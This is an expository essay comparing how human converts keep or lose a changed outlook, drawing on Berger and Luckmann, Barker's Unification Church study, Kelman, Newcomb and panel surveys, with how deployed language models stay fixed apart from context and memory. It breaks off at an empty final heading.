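# How converts go on changing after conversion, and how deployed language models do and do not

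## What is being compared when a convert is set beside a deployed model?

Conversion is a lasting change in an adult's basic outlook and identity. It may be religious, as when a lapsed Methodist becomes a Buddhist, or secular, as when the novelist Arthur Koestler became a communist in 1931. A large language model, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, goes through something superficially similar. A company first trains it on an enormous quantity of text, then trains it again to behave as an assistant with a particular character and values. One can think of this second round of training as the model's conversion. Psychologists and sociologists have studied converts for more than a century, and it would be useful if some of what they know applied to models. Whether it does depends a good deal on what happens after conversion, because a convert goes on learning for life, while most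 models stop learning when the company releases them.

### How a model acquires its character

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's, and together the weights determine how the model responds to any input. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them little by little until the network does something useful. A snapshot of the weights therefore captures whatever the model has learned.

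The first stage is pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word across a huge body of text. According to the *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a model fresh from this stage is not especially good at answering questions or following instructions. It is good at continuing a text, including the speech of anyone who might appear in one, such as a physician, a pirate or a preacher.

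Post-training then turns this versatile predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies, and training pushes the model toward the kind they ranked higher. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded on tasks whose answers a program can check. Together, these methods produce the Assistant persona, the helpful character that a model adopts by default. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training draws out one of them and refines it. In Anthropic's lay version of the idea, the user's request fills one side of a dialogue and the model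 writes the Assistant's side.

Post-training has become a major stage of model training at the leading companies. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding company Cursor, reports that post-training its own model took more computing than pretraining the base model had. Computing is a poor measure of how much each stage changes a model, but if post-training is a conversion, it is better compared to a prolonged one than a sudden one.

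Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how firmly post-training fixes a model in the Assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, they instructed three openly available models to play 275 different characters, recorded the models' internal activity for each, and looked for the main ways in which the characters differed. The largest dimension ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to characters such as the reviewer and the consultant, and the default Assistant lay almost at the consultant's end. They found nearly the same dimensions in a pretrained-only version of one of the models, which suggests that post-training had moved the model to a position along dimensions it already had. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the persona.

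### What a conversation leaves behind

A model is released, or deployed, after post-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Frozen weights do not change while the model is in use, so praise or correction that a user types into a chat has no effect on them. If every user's feedback did alter the weights, according to Transformer's article, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it lose its original training.

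Yet a model's answers also depend on what a user has just told it, through the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. With each new message, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The largest windows on Claude models hold a million tokens (fragments of text that average about three and a half English characters). Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

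Suppose a user spends an hour on Tuesday arguing that it is wrong to eat animals. The model's first replies set out both sides, but by the end it agrees with her. When she then asks what to cook for Sunday lunch, it proposes a mushroom pie. On Thursday she asks again in a new conversation, and it proposes roast chicken. The model produced each reply from the text of that day's conversation, and only Tuesday's included the argument. Its weights were the same throughout, so the different answer on Thursday was not a sign that the argument had worn off.

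If the application has a memory feature, the model might write a note on Tuesday, perhaps that this user eats no meat. On Thursday the application inserts the note ahead of her first message, and she gets the pie. Anthropic's lesson for beginners also uses a Tuesday and a Thursday, and compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on notes he has left for himself. Only one sentence in a file remains from the hour of argument. Other users still get roast chicken, and she will too if she deletes the note. Something similar can happen within a single long conversation. When the text nears the limit of the window, the application may have the model summarise it and replace the original with the summary, which developers call compaction. The conversation then continues, possibly without some of its details.

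### What sociologists mean by conversion

The sociologist David Snow spent a year and a half as a participant observer in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement that recruited actively in the 1970s. That fieldwork led to a complaint in *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) that scholars had written at length about the causes and stages of conversion without explaining how to recognise a convert. Many had simply counted members as converts. But members vary in how they belong and how committed they are, and they often join in a group's rituals without adopting its outlook. Snow and Machalek cite a study of a UFO cult that found only a weak link between taking part and converting. They conclude that membership may be necessary for conversion but is rarely if ever sufficient.

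The warning applies to any statistic about people who stay in a movement or leave it. People may keep the outlook after they stop attending, or attend every week without ever having had it. Public displays are not much more reliable as evidence of the outlook. Groups put considerable pressure on newcomers to testify or speak in tongues, often at emotional moments, and Snow and Machalek report an earlier observation that many avowed converts show very little permanent change in behaviour.

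On their account, conversion does change the convert's "universe of discourse", the shared system of meanings through which a person interprets experience. They detect the change in how converts talk. Converts retell their past as a time of error. They trace events of every kind to a single cause; one quoted example is Koestler's description of the universe falling into place like the pieces of a jigsaw. They refuse to compare their belief with anyone else's. They also carry the role of convert into every part of life. One tennis player in Nichiren Shoshu said that two recent tournaments had felt like playing for world peace.

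This test of speech cannot simply be applied to language models. Lu and colleagues got their models to play a zealot and a prophet, among other characters, with only a short written instruction. With the right instruction, a model could presumably show all the marks of a convert's speech within a paragraph. Snow and Machalek listened to people who talked the same way around their families and employers, with whom they had to keep getting along. When a model uses the same words, they may be evidence only of what is in its context window.

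A better criterion for both sides is persistence. A change is persistent if it still shapes behaviour after the situation that caused it has ended. Tuesday's argument about meat fails this test if no note was saved, and barely passes if one was. Post-training and a real conversion pass easily, but an ecstatic evening that leaves no trace by the following month fails. Persistent change in an AI system during its use is continual learning, whether it occurs in the weights, stored memory or another part of the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* use the term only for changes to the weights. The wider sense is more useful for a comparison with converts, because people also keep some of what they have learned in written notes.

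### The analogy and the objection to it

The simplest form of the analogy treats pretraining as upbringing and post-training as conversion. Upbringing gives a person a language, knowledge and familiarity with many ways of living, and conversion then makes one outlook dominant. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, the psychologist William James described conversion as new or peripheral ideas coming to form the habitual centre of a person's energy. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant in much the same way, as a character drawn out from among many and made the default.

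Converts leave an earlier outlook behind, and Snow and Machalek insist that conversion means the displacement of one universe of discourse by another. The analogy has a real flaw here, because a pretrained model has no single earlier outlook to displace, but it may still be useful.

The objection from time is more serious. A researcher who interviews converts five years on is measuring the conversion together with five years of further learning from meetings, new friends, approval and disappointments. A released model has normally undergone only the first part of that process, because its weights do not change after release. So if most converts to some movement were still faithful after five years, or if most had fallen away, neither result would show whether post-training lasts, since the later learning may have caused it.

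Preachers noticed the importance of the years after conversion long before sociologists did. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, would not preach where he could not afterwards gather his hearers into societies to instruct and encourage them. His contemporary George Whitefield preached across Britain and America without doing the same. Late in life, Whitefield conceded that Wesley had been wiser and called his own people "a rope of sand". Snow and Machalek take the story from a biographer of Wesley who was not neutral, and two preachers are too few to establish a general pattern. But the story shows that the moment of awakening may settle little by itself. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann argued that having a conversion matters much less than continuing to take it seriously.

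The difference is easier to see when the ways in which each side can change stand next to one another.

| Channel | In a person | In a deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses or weights | Change throughout life, with experience | Normally stay fixed from release onward |
| Present situation or context | Company, place and mood affect conduct and usually leave a memory | Text in the context window affects replies, and has no further effect once the conversation ends |
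| Notes or stored memory | Diaries, letters and scriptures, for those who reread them | Saved notes that the application inserts into later conversations |
| Replacement by a new version | No counterpart | The developer trains and releases a successor |

In a person, the rows affect one another. An evening's conversation begins as a present situation, but the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly, and the neocortex adjusts its connections more gradually. By the next morning, some of the conversation already belongs to the first row. Transformer's article stresses that today's language models have nothing that does the hippocampus's job, so nothing passes from the context window into the weights. Ordinarily, a conversation can affect the weights only indirectly, if a company collects feedback from users, trains a new version on it, tests that version and releases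 it.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights behind an existing model identifier and releases improved versions under new ones. Behaviour can still differ slightly under an old identifier because the surrounding software changes, including the safety classifiers and the procedure for sampling each word. A user who says Claude has changed since the spring may well be right about the product. In most such cases, though, she is talking to a different model, whereas a convert's friends are still talking to the same person.

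"Static apart from the context window" is a fair description of the usual deployed model in 2026. Stored memory in ordinary consumer products is one exception. A few systems go further and change their weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses and ships a new version as often as every five hours. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited its own weights and became more accurate on problems it had never seen.

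## What keeps a convert converted?

Most converts live among people who can strengthen or weaken what they have learned. *The Social Construction of Reality* (Berger and Luckmann, 1966) contains one of the best-known accounts of lasting conversion, which explains it almost entirely by the influence of those people. The passage on conversion is in the third part of the book, under the heading "Maintenance and Transformation of Subjective Reality", on pages 176 to 181 of the Penguin edition. It depends on the previous ten pages, which discuss how anyone, convert or not, goes on believing that the world is the way it seems.

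### Why a view of the world needs upkeep

In their view, converts stay converted mainly through talk, very little of which is argument. When a wife tells her husband to have a good day at the office, her remark makes sense only if marriage, salaried work and the railway timetable are much as the couple suppose. She asserts nothing about any of them, but hearing the remark every morning helps to keep them real. Religious talk presumably works in the same way. A woman whose friend promises to pray about her job interview hears the friend take God's existence for granted, without any argument for it.

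Some people's remarks matter more than others'. Berger and Luckmann distinguish "significant others", such as a spouse or close friends, from a "chorus" of acquaintances. On their view, a Catholic can work for years beside unbelieving colleagues without much danger to his faith, but an unbelieving wife is very likely to threaten it. Still, ten acquaintances who repeat an opinion one after another may begin to outweigh a best friend who denies it. Frequent conversation generally has more effect than occasional conversation, though lovers who meet only once a month may talk intensely enough to make up for it.

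Berger uses the term "plausibility structure" for the people and institutions whose daily agreement makes a view of the world seem real. That agreement also keeps doubt down. Someone who begins to doubt while living among believers feels slightly ridiculous because he knows they would be amused if he spoke up, so he dismisses the doubt and carries on. The doubt becomes more definite if he discusses it, and harder to dismiss if he moves away.

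On this account, a convert who spent a year away from other believers would come back changed, whereas a released model needs no such contact to stay as it is.

### The steps of alternation

Berger and Luckmann use the word "alternation" for a change so extensive that a person "switches worlds". Karlenzig's encyclopedia entry *Alternation* credits Berger with coining the term. Religious conversion is the historical model, and political indoctrination and psychotherapy are later imitations. The change is never quite total, since the convert keeps his body and most of his memories, but it goes deeper than ordinary adult learning. An adult who takes a job on a more relaxed campus soon finds it natural to go to work without a tie. To find it natural to go without clothes, he would have to undo something he learned as a small child, from people he depended on and before he knew of any alternative.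 Conversion is closer to the second case. It has to reproduce some of the conditions of childhood while also dismantling an existing outlook, which childhood learning did not have to do.

Before anything else, a convert needs a group in which the new view is ordinary. Saul of Tarsus may have become Paul on his own on the road to Damascus, but Berger and Luckmann hold that he could remain Paul only among Christians who recognised him as such.

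The convert also needs strong emotional ties to particular members of that group, who act as guides and on whom he depends rather as a child depends on its parents. Berger and Luckmann insist that no radical change of outlook happens without this attachment, so reading the group's books is not enough.

Separation from people who hold the old view comes next. Ideally the convert moves away from them. If he can't, the group gives him reasons to discount their opinions, for instance that they are unbelievers or still caught in bourgeois consciousness. Separation matters most in the early months. Later the convert can mix with outsiders again, with some care. Old friends threaten his new beliefs for longer than strangers do, because they are more likely to refuse to take his conversion seriously.

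Finally, the convert retells the past. Everything before the conversion becomes either error or preparation, as in "then I thought, now I know". Parents and former friends do not recognise their part in this story and usually object. Some converts even add events that never happened, and Berger and Luckmann think they may do so sincerely, because they are bringing the past into line with what now seems obviously true. Snow and Machalek treated this retelling as a sign that someone is a convert. For Berger and Luckmann, it also helps to keep the person converted. Someone who has told everyone that his former life was a mistake will find it awkward to go back to it.

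The chapter offers examples but no data, and parts of it would be hard to refute. Berger and Luckmann allow that a Catholic cut off from other Catholics for many years may go on praying and calling himself a Catholic, but they say that his practices will become empty of "living" reality. That lets them discount any isolated believer who seems to have kept the faith. They make a bolder claim about an imagined sect of "Ichthyosophists", who believe that a diet of raw fish lets them communicate with beings from outer space. If the sect has a secluded community, suitable staff and a sufficiently elaborate doctrine, they write, it will probably succeed with anyone it manages to lure inside. That claim is testable, and at the end of the 1970s two researchers studied a movement whose methods were fairly close to those of the imagined sect.

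### Who joined the Unification Church, and who stayed

The Unification Church was founded by Sun Myung Moon, a Korean preacher whose followers believed he was the Messiah. Outsiders called its members Moonies. The church recruited through residential workshops, the first of which lasted only a couple of days. According to The Spectator (1984), members never left a guest alone at these workshops and gave him a great deal of flattering attention.

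For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter gave psychological tests to guests in the United States at several points in a 21-day sequence of these workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out. The 29% who continued felt more warmly towards the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. In the end, 9% of the original guests joined. The joiners believed the church's teaching no more strongly, and felt no closer to its members, than the people who stayed past the first weekend but left before the end. However, the joiners had weaker personal ties outside the church.

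So a guest could accept the doctrine and enjoy the company but still leave, apparently because they had people to go home to. This fits Berger and Luckmann's account well, but the groups were very small. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) gives Galanter's sample as 104, which means that about nine people joined and about 21 dropped out late. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in belief between them. Galanter's comparison is also only about joining, so it doesn't show whether the nine were still members five years later.

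An older study of the same movement supports this. Lofland and Stark (1965) found that people who joined tended to have more ties to members than to outsiders, according to Everton's *Networks and Religion*, a review of research on social ties in religious life. Most religious groups recruit through friendships of this kind. The Hare Krishnas were an exception because they required members to cut all their outside ties, which left them no outside friends to recruit. Separation may help a group keep its converts, but it can also make recruiting new ones harder.

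Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed more people than Galanter did, and for longer. Her study covered more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years.

Published figures for these results differ. The Spectator's review of Barker's book reports that 10% of guests joined for more than a week and 4% were still full-time members two years later. Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a writer who says that fewer than 25% joined for more than a week and 5% remained after one year. Barker's own summaries, in the 2011 article and in *Religious Movements* (1986), say that 90% did not join and that most joiners had left within two years, so about 10% of guests joined and fewer than 5% were still members after two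 years. This matches the Spectator's figures but not the 25%. The 25% may include people who stayed for a further workshop without joining, as 29% of Galanter's guests did. The quoted writer adds that fewer than one in 200 of all visitors to a centre were members two years later, which is consistent with the other figures because many more people visited a centre than attended a workshop.

Fewer than half of the joiners stayed for two years, or about 40% on The Spectator's figures. This is a better measure of whether conversion lasts than the proportion of all guests who stayed, because most guests never converted.

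Barker rejected the claim that the church brainwashed people, concluding that its techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Her figures are also evidence against the Ichthyosophist example. Most people who joined later left, although the church usually expected full-time members to live together and work for the movement all day, which gave them the community, the close ties and the separation that Berger and Luckmann describe. The 90% who did not join are weaker evidence, since a weekend may well be too short to form attachments like those of childhood. Barker adds that a large majority of the first cohort of children born to members have since left too. Berger and Luckmann would expect what people learn in childhood to be the hardest to dislodge, although these children presumably met plenty of outsiders as they grew up. A plausibility structure may be necessary for lasting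 conversion, but it is clearly not enough.

All these figures count members, who, as Snow and Machalek warned, are not always believers.

Social ties still make a large difference to who stays. Everton reports a study by Stark and Bainbridge (1980) of a group that expected the world to end soon. Of the leaders' direct relatives, 14% quit, compared with 25% of people more distantly connected, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of members who had no relatives in the group. Everton suggests that close-knit groups keep people in line because members can easily see what the others are doing, and because anyone who strays risks losing people he cares about.

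People can have reasons to keep attending church that don't require belief. Everton's review covers work by Ellison and Sherkat (1995) on Black churches in the rural American South, where the church was for a long time the main source of entertainment, mutual aid and social standing. They argued that some people went to services mainly to avoid disapproval, and went just often enough to avoid it. In survey data from 1979 and 1980, 41% of respondents in the rural South attended a few times a month, compared with 21% outside the South, which fits their argument. Their measure of social ties was crude, since it only counted how often people saw their friends. But if they are right, some of these people would stop attending once their neighbours no longer noticed who stayed away.

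### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman spent much of his career studying the difference between behaviour that depends on being watched and behaviour that does not. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, traces the idea to his doctoral research. He gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then asked them to write essays giving their own opinions. He pressed one group to support the message and promised them an attractive reward, while the other group had much more freedom. More of the pressed pupils wrote what he wanted, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer group had changed their minds more.

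This suggested a simple division between conforming in public and accepting in private. Religious and political converts of the "true believer" kind did not fit this division. Their beliefs really had changed, but Kelman thought the new beliefs were not fully integrated into the converts' own values and still depended heavily on outside support. He therefore divided social influence into three processes.

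| Process | Why the person accepts the influence | When the change shows | What brings it to an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | When whoever controls the rewards can observe the behaviour | Rewards come to depend on something else |
| Identification | To form or keep a relationship that is part of how the person defines himself | When he has that relationship in mind | The relationship stops satisfying him, or he sees a better way to have one |
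| Internalization | Because the new belief or conduct fits values he already has | Whenever those values bear on the matter | He comes to think that something else would serve the values better |

Suppose three members of a strict church give up alcohol. One does it because the elders would find out if he drank. Another does it because he admires the pastor and wants to be like him. The third has always cared about his children's safety, and a sermon has persuaded him that his drinking puts them at risk. All three behave the same at home, but on a business trip abroad the first man orders a beer. The second probably doesn't if he phoned the pastor that afternoon, though he might after a month away. The third orders water, and would keep doing so if the church closed.

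Kelman tested the scheme in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen each listened to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to have power over rewards and punishments, one seemed attractive, one seemed expert and trustworthy, and one seemed none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one when they thought the speaker would see their answers, one when the speaker was merely on their minds, and one when neither was the case. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when they expected him to see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it as long as they were thinking of him, and those who had heard the expert speaker showed it in all three conditions.

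Hearing one recording is very different from converting, and the experiment tested the conditions under which an opinion appears, which is not quite the same as how many years it lasts. A later experiment by Kelman gives some evidence of how deep the change went. He played people a message in favour of a new science education programme. For some listeners, the message named admired groups that approved of the programme, and for others, it explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility. Opinions in the second group depended less on having the speaker in mind, and people applied them more readily to other issues.

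Kelman's identification is very close to the emotional attachment that Berger and Luckmann think every convert must have. They hold that a convert will always need a community to sustain the change. In Kelman's scheme, he may need the community less and less if he finds that the new outlook serves values he held all along, or comes to base his other opinions on it. Even internalized conduct can give way to a competing value or a difficult situation, and a man who gave up drink for his children's sake may start again when they have grown up.

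A convert's behaviour inside the group is poor evidence of which of the three processes is at work, because all three lead people to behave well there. To tell them apart, one has to see what people do once the group is no longer around them, preferably for a long time.

### Bennington women after graduation

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb had such an opportunity almost by accident. In 1934 he took a job at Bennington College, a new and very small women's college in Vermont. According to Converse's memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, the move baffled his colleagues in Cleveland. The students came from wealthy and often deeply conservative families, and they arrived during the Depression at a college where people routinely discussed radical reform. Newcomb was not a detached observer, since he helped organise political groups among the students.

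He measured the students' political attitudes over their years at the college. On average, they became steadily more liberal from year to year and left with very different political views from those they had arrived with. The change was greatest among the students who were most involved in college affairs and whom the others most respected. We would expect this if the women were taking on the views of a community they wanted to belong to, but women who changed quickly may also have become popular because of it.

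Moving to the left at college is a milder change than becoming a Buddhist or a communist, and probably only some of these women underwent a conversion in the full sense. They are still useful for studying persistence, because they lost the whole community all at once when they graduated. When Newcomb went back to the same women in about 1960, they were middle-aged and their attitudes had stayed impressively stable. According to Converse, the stability was as clear among the women the college had converted as among those who had arrived liberal.

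That last comparison matters most because, if the converts had needed Bennington to keep them liberal, they should have slipped back after leaving, while the women who had grown up liberal stayed liberal. Newcomb and the sociologist Duane Alwin were working on a further round of interviews when Newcomb died in 1984. The proposal, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, was to telephone about 400 of the women and compare their answers with those from the 1930s and 1960s, a span of about fifty years.

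This result seems to count against Berger and Luckmann, because the women still held their college politics a quarter of a century after leaving. One explanation is that they had internalized their politics, in Kelman's sense, and no longer needed anyone to agree with them. By 1960 the reforms of the 1930s were also an ordinary part of American life, so it took less courage to approve of them. Newcomb emphasized the company the women kept after college. They had tended to marry men and make friends who shared the opinions they had formed there. If he was right, they had replaced one plausibility structure with another, and the result is consistent with Berger and Luckmann's account.

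### Do people choose company to suit their values?

One objection to Newcomb's explanation is that the husbands may have had no effect. A woman with firm liberal opinions might marry a liberal because she likes liberals, and thirty years later they might still agree because neither had any reason to change. Their agreement would then result from her lasting values rather than help preserve them.

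Husbands and wives do tend to resemble each other in politics and churchgoing. PsyPost reports research by the political scientist John Alford in which the similarity score for American spouses was more than 0.6 for political ideology and just over 0.7 for frequency of church attendance, but between 0 and 0.2 for personality traits such as extroversion. These scores don't show whether couples began alike or grew alike. Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin compared a 1965 survey of families with 2015 surveys of spouses and their children, and also used national voter files from 2014 and 2016. They found that political agreement between spouses had risen substantially, mainly because people were choosing partners by their politics.

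So selection is real, and it seems to be strong in recent marriages. It is less certain how much it applies to the Bennington women, most of whom must have married well before 1965, and so before the rise that Iyengar and colleagues describe. A husband chosen for his opinions can also still influence his wife after they marry. Iyengar and colleagues themselves say that agreement between spouses goes on to create an echo chamber.

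The best test would look at company that people did not choose for its opinions. Relatives come close, and members of the doomsday group who had relatives in it were much less likely to quit. This comparison is imperfect, because relatives who thought the group's beliefs absurd presumably never joined, and the leaders' relatives may have had a standing that other members lacked. Among Galanter's guests, the late dropouts believed as much as the joiners did. A simple preference for like-minded company would have kept both groups in the church, but something outside it drew the dropouts away. The Bennington students changed their opinions after they arrived, so choosing a college that suited their existing opinions can't easily explain the change. However, a conservative family's daughter who picked an experimental college may have been readier than most to change.

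None of this is decisive, but together it makes it unlikely that the company people keep only reflects their values. More plausibly, each affects the other over time. A woman might acquire her politics at twenty from people she admires, choose a man who shares them at twenty-five, and then live with him for thirty years, during which hardly anyone she loves suggests that she is wrong. Berger and Luckmann also allow for influence in both directions. They point out that a man whose wife and friends contradict his idea of himself can change the idea, or get divorced and find other friends.

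Converts can partly choose what influences them later, which lets them protect a change that is still fragile. A deployed model can't make that choice, because it answers whoever opens the conversation.

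## How much do adults in general go on changing their values?

If most adults keep their views as the Bennington women did, a convert who goes on learning for life may differ less from a model with frozen weights than one would expect. People learn names, skills and facts until they die, but it is less obvious that experience keeps changing their values or that the changes last.

Adults often give different answers when surveys ask them the same question twice, but this doesn't always mean their values have changed. If a woman gives different answers in 2008 and 2010 when asked whether the government should do more to reduce differences in income, she may have changed her mind, been in a worse mood the second time, or misread the question. Researchers need at least three interviews to begin to separate these explanations.

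### Two accounts of a changed answer

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person arrives at an answer. ("Personal culture" is a sociologist's term for one person's attitudes, values and habits.) In the active updating model, she starts from her previous answer and adjusts it for whatever has happened since:

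yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is her answer at interview t, and vₜ is the effect of recent experience. Each effect becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so if losing her job in 2009 changed what she said in 2010, it still influences what she says in 2012. The model doesn't require her to be rational or even to notice the change.

In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline, U, which she acquired before the survey began:

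yₜ = U + vₜ

Losing her job may still affect her answer in 2010, but by 2012 the effect is gone and she answers from the same baseline as before. If v varies a lot, her answers will too, but always around U.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 7, and she answers 2 in 2008 and 6 in 2010. Under active updating, the best guess for 2012 is 6, because the 2 is simply out of date. Under settled dispositions, the 2 and the 6 are equally good evidence of her baseline, so the best guess is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

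E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

E(y₃) is the expected third answer and α is a constant. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. It is 0 if people answer at random and approaches 1 if they are very consistent. φ, the important quantity here, is the share of the predictive weight on the second answer rather than the first. With α at 0 and β at 1, a φ of 1 gives the active updating prediction of 6, and a φ of 0.5 gives the settled prediction of 4. A φ of 0.6 gives 4.4, which is much closer to the settled prediction.

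### Four years of American opinion

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey included three panels, and the people in each were interviewed three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items, covering politics, race, sex and religion as well as habits such as going to bars. For each item, they compared a version of the equation that fixed φ at 0.5 with one that let it vary, using a statistic that penalises extra parameters.

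The fixed version did better for 75 items, about 40%, so these showed no sign of lasting change. The other 108 showed some, but usually not much, with most values of φ between 0.5 and 0.6.

One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is a survey question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape, which had a φ of 0.62, higher than three-quarters of the other items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 switched between the first and second. If every switch had been a temporary fluctuation around a fixed baseline, about half of the switchers, or 129, should have repeated their new answer at the third interview. In fact 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed a lasting change. This is probably too low, because the expected 129 would also include some people who really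 changed their minds. Allowing for that roughly doubles the number to 37, which is still under 2%.

By their own way of counting, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most items, and no item reached 5%.

Vaisey and Kiley repeated the exercise with a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They used all three answers instead of only predicting the third, and they treated each panel separately, which gave 536 data sets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, with the rest unclear. Active updating fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

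People can also change their beliefs and partly change back within a single conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tracked people's beliefs over several turns with a persuader. About half barely changed their beliefs. The others changed theirs a good deal early on and then partly reverted, but still ended well away from where they had started. An experiment this short can't show what they believed a month later.

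The survey results don't prove that adults never change. Errors in recording or understanding an answer look just like temporary changes of opinion, so they push φ towards 0.5. A shift that moves everyone equally in one direction doesn't affect φ, because the constant α absorbs it. The respondents were also at least 18, and the younger ones were still changing on some items. Lasting change in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after the age of 30. But on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people showed more lasting change, perhaps because the young had not yet had to think about it.

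### Longer panels

Four years is a short time to observe change in a person. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels from five countries, some of which followed people for decades, and 428 measures of attitudes, values and behaviour. To the models of settled dispositions and active updating, Lersch added a third, in which each person has a baseline and moves slowly away from it in a straight line, with fluctuations. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues), 297 measures fitted the new model best, 112 fitted settled dispositions, and none fitted active updating.

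On most measures, adults change in ways that last, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If opinions follow a bell curve, a person who started exactly in the middle would move past about 3% of the population in ten years and, at the same rate, about 11% in forty.

Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, think the argument over whether adults change has distracted from the question of how much they change. For 609 items from seven surveys, they estimated the variation due to steady change within people and the variation due to stable differences between people. They then calculated change's share of the two combined, which leaves out fluctuation and error. The median share was 9%, and no item's share exceeded 26%. On more than 80% of the American items, the share was smaller among people with a degree than among people without one. They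 suggest that college settles people's outlook, which is roughly what seems to have happened at Bennington.

This measure may understate how much adults change over a lifetime, because the 9% covers only change during the years of the survey. If a woman joins a panel at 60, anything she learned between 20 and 59 counts as part of her stable difference from other people, so the 9% can't be read as the share of her outlook that she formed as an adult.

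Even the largest events of adult life appear to change political beliefs very little, which would be surprising if experience continually reshaped people. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) examined how marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement affected 40 measures of political belief in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. To separate the effect of an event from whatever was happening in the country at the time, Keskintürk compared people who went through it with similar people who had not, or not yet. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main exception was starting work, which moved some answers about immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction. The larger shifts tended to be among people with less interest in politics.

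### How much this narrows the contrast

Over a few years, then, a typical adult's opinions behave rather like a deployed model's replies. The baseline U corresponds to the frozen weights, and v to the text in the context window. Anyone who objects that a convert's values keep changing for decades while a model's stay fixed is probably overestimating how much most people's values change.

Unlike a released model's weights, however, a person's baseline can move if something important enough happens. Between 2006 and 2014, leading American politicians came out in favour of gay marriage, and all six of Kiley and Vaisey's items on gay rights showed lasting change. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a lot in those years, but mainly because younger people were replacing older ones. That is closer to how a company changes its product, by retiring one model and releasing another.

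People whose answers stay stable may also still be influenced by other people. A survey could not distinguish a woman whose husband and friends keep confirming her views from one who has stopped listening to anybody. Keskintürk's results count somewhat against Berger and Luckmann's account, since divorce or unemployment ought to disturb the daily conversation that they think maintains a person's views. But a divorced socialist may keep all her socialist friends, so the test would be stronger if it covered people who had lost most of their like-minded company at once.

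A defender of lifelong learning could also reply that surveys measure the wrong things. A woman might agree at both 25 and 55 that people should help the poor, but mean voting for higher taxes the first time and taking in a homeless relative the second. Her answer would be the same even though her conduct and her idea of herself had changed. Snow and Machalek looked for conversion in how people interpret events of every kind, and multiple-choice questions would miss most of that.

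I find this reply only partly convincing.

The surveys covered some behavior, and changes in behavior were more lasting than changes in private opinions. Switching party, for instance, was more lasting than a change in how liberal or conservative people felt. But nobody has shown that people's values usually change a lot while their survey answers stay the same, and the slow change that Lersch found is small even when added up over a working life.

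### Are converts an exception?

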